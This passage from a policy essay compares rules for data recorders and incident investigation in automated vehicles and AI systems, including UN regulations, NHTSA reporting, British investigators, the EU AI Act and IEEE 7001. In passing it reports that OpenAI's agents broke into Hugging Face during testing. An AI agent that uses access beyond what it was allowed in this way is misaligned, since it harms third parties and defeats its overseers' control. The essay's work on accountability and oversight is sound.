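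More seriously, the record could mislead a reader about responsibility. It correctly shows that the system was off at impact, but the driver had taken over less than two seconds earlier, in an emergency that the system had failed to prevent. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, an advisory report from the British transport research company TRL, Chen and Hynd (2025) say that a main use of such a recorder is to establish who was in control, because in Britain that would decide whether the company behind the system is liable. Here, a reader would need to consider the takeover entry together with the one before it.

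The two regulations would leave the investigator in different positions:

| Question | Regulation 157 | Draft Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in control at impact? | The driver, for less than two seconds | The same |
| How hard did the car brake, and from when? | Only that emergency braking began in a certain second | Continuous data on the car's motion |
| Was the man visible to a camera? | No answer | Images from the last seven seconds, or about 210 metres |
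| When did the software detect him, and as what? | No answer | Perhaps, from the recorded sensor information |
| Why did it not brake sooner? | No answer | No direct answer, but fewer possible causes |

Under Regulation 157, an ordinary event data recorder might supply the speed and braking data, but Chen and Hynd point out that these devices typically record only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may not record a collision with a person.

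If the images showed the man in full view for five seconds, the investigator could rule out that he was hidden and concentrate on the software. The investigator would still need the manufacturer's engineering logs and design rules, as the NTSB did in Tempe, to find out whether the software missed him, mistook him for part of the van or expected him to step aside.

### Crash reports in America, inspectors in Britain

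In the United States, the same crash would lead to a report but not necessarily a recording. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

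The form has fields for the speed, place and circumstances, a written narrative and the kinds of data the company holds, such as video. NHTSA learns from the form that evidence exists and can then demand it. The public sees less, because companies can claim that the narrative and the software version are confidential. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect these reports for three more years, with changes that it says reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information.

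The order has two weaknesses as a source of explanations. It covers only crashes, so Waymo need not report a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA had to get its evidence on the Austin buses through a separate request. Companies also can report only the crashes they know about. A company whose cars send back more data will learn about and report more crashes, which makes its record look worse than that of a company with less data. NHTSA warns users of the figures about this.

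Britain has established who will investigate automated vehicle incidents but has not yet settled what data the vehicles must store. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors who identify causes rather than assign blame. The government still has to complete the secondary legislation, and it aims to have the full scheme operating in the second half of 2027. The Department for Transport commissioned TRL to specify the recorder data that the department would propose to the UN. TRL's collision investigators sorted the possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves", and the team worked through plausible incidents to check that each item was needed. Starting with what investigators need is sensible, because a list based on what is easy to store will tend to leave out the data they need most.

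TRL had earlier proposed how the investigations themselves might run. Arnold and Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, wrote for small fleets without an operator on board, at speeds up to 20 mph, though they thought the principles would apply more widely. They gave the work to three bodies:

- The police would look for offences by people. In the motorway crash they might ask whether the van's driver had put out a warning, or what the woman in the car was doing.
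- A regulator would check whether the vehicle had performed as its manufacturer had claimed when it won approval, and could impose sanctions.
- An independent authority, modelled on Britain's air, marine and rail investigators, would look for causes without assigning blame and publish recommendations. At first it would investigate every collision above a certain level of severity. Later, with more data, it would look for patterns across many incidents.

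All three could be at work on one crash. The regulator's part of the framework has a weakness, because Arnold and Perren expect the manufacturer, supported by the operator, to find the cause, since nobody else understands the software as well. The regulator would then be judging a manufacturer on that manufacturer's own explanation. Their design relies on the independent authority to remedy this, so it matters whether that authority has the staff and the legal power to read the raw data itself.

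### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules on records, but they apply only to AI it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and letting its users monitor how it works.

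Article 12 lists the events to be logged only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. Anyone building another kind of system has to work out which events count as "relevant". Leue and colleagues cite an analysis of the Act that found its provisions too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

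Under Article 19, the provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Companies that use the system have a matching duty. Six months is short compared with the time it can take to file a lawsuit. Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla two years after the Key Largo crash, and under a rule like this, a company that had no reason to expect a claim could have deleted its logs by then.

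Authorities can demand the logs with a reasoned request. The Act gives injured people no such right, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to doing so. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer that can't find its records would then have to rebut that presumption.

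Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

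In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, that last rule would not have preserved the old model for the regulator to test, because it requires only notice. A provider that sent a message and then installed the update might well have complied. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reports under Article 73 among the tasks of an investigator with grey-box access, and note that outsiders have no standard way to obtain evidence from a provider.

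None of this was due to apply before 2 August 2026, and the EU has since moved the date. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers Articles 12 and 19 and the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have almost no systems to cover until those rules take effect.

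Even when fully in force, the Act would not cover most of the failures described in earlier sections. Cars are largely outside these articles because they fall under EU vehicle law, which includes type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Article 12 would probably not cover the agent that steered clients to a fraudulent product, because investment advice is not on the list of high-risk uses, although financial regulators have their own record-keeping rules. The Act also exempts testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were undergoing such testing when they broke into Hugging Face. A separate duty, in effect since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, but it does not specify what an agent's log must contain.

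### The scale in IEEE 7001

None of these laws requires a system to record why it chose one action over another. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE, covers such records. Winfield, who proposed the ethical black box, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 (none) to 5, separately for each of five audiences: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

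For accident investigators, the scale rises roughly from being able to establish what the system did, to having a dedicated recorder, to having records of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. A designer can use it to specify the level a new system should reach or to assess an existing one. The recorder specified in Regulation 157 could not reach the top of such a scale, because it stores no reason for braking or steering.

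Grading by audience is useful because a system can serve one audience well and another badly. The smart coffee machine that tells Bob why his order failed may keep no log, so it would score decently for users and poorly for investigators.

The standard is voluntary and does not prescribe a level for any product, so a manufacturer can apply it honestly and report a 0. It would matter more if a regulator or a large buyer required "at least level 3 for investigators". A high score is also little evidence that a system's recorded reasons match how it made its decisions, since a driving model that stores a fluent sentence with every manoeuvre might seem to meet a requirement for reasons.

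### How much to require

Investigators and researchers such as Winfield and Jirotka want systems to record more than the law now requires. They argue that it is better to record too much and delete what nobody needs, since nobody can make a missing record afterwards.

Manufacturers do not oppose recorders in principle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supported the global technical regulation but objected to many of its details. It says that the new reports would duplicate those under the Standing General Order and that the thresholds for reporting are too low. An injury that needs "medical attention" could mean a visit to a pharmacy for a bandage, and an automated car might need towing after a minor knock to a sensor. These are reasonable objections to the reporting rules but weaker objections to recording,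 since the car would store the data whether or not the manufacturer had to file a report.

The storage needed depends mostly on what triggers the recorder. If a camera saves ten images a second, at about 300 kilobytes each, for the 14 seconds in the UN draft, one recording takes up only 42 megabytes. But if hard braking also triggers the recorder, and a city bus brakes hard ten times a day, six months of recordings would take up about 76 gigabytes per camera. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), from the international carmakers' and European suppliers' associations, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that a heavy vehicle must store for months. It proposes relying on a detected collision instead, optionally with a trigger from the airbag system or a new independent one. That would keep storage small, but near misses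 would go unrecorded. A shorter storage period for events without a collision seems a better compromise.

The Alliance also lists risks to confidential business information among its main concerns. But a rule can require a record without making it public, as Regulation 157 does, and aviation investigators already handle secret material.

When NHTSA proposed in 2012 to make event data recorders compulsory in new cars, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, pressed for limits on the data and driver control over it. NHTSA dropped the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new cars had recorders by then. A 2015 federal law makes a recorder's data the property of the car's owner or lessee, with exceptions for court orders and some safety investigations.

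Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) keeps ordinary recorders from identifying people by excluding the vehicle's identification number, its location, the date and time, and information about the driver. Regulation 157 allows a country to require that, when an investigator reads the two recorders together, the time of each event appears only as seconds before the crash. This protects the driver, but without a clock time, nobody can match the record with a phone log, a traffic camera, or a streaming company's records like those that contradicted the safety driver in Tempe.

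Images also show bystanders. The UN draft limits this by saving only the seconds around a trigger, although the car must constantly hold the latest images in memory to do so. The guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would also let users see on the car's display when the automation switched on and off, with restrictions on the time stamps for data protection. The woman in the motorway crash could then check when the automation was on, the most important fact in her case, without asking the manufacturer, but the man she hit could not.

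A legal duty to store reasons would be harder to write than a duty to store images. For software with readable rules, the reasons are easy to log and useful to have. For a large neural network, a manufacturer could satisfy the duty with generated text that nobody can check. A more useful law would require manufacturers to record the inputs and the exact software version, and to give investigators continued access to that version so they could test explanations themselves. Regulation 157 already requires the version number, but no rule in force requires a manufacturer to keep the old software running for anyone else.
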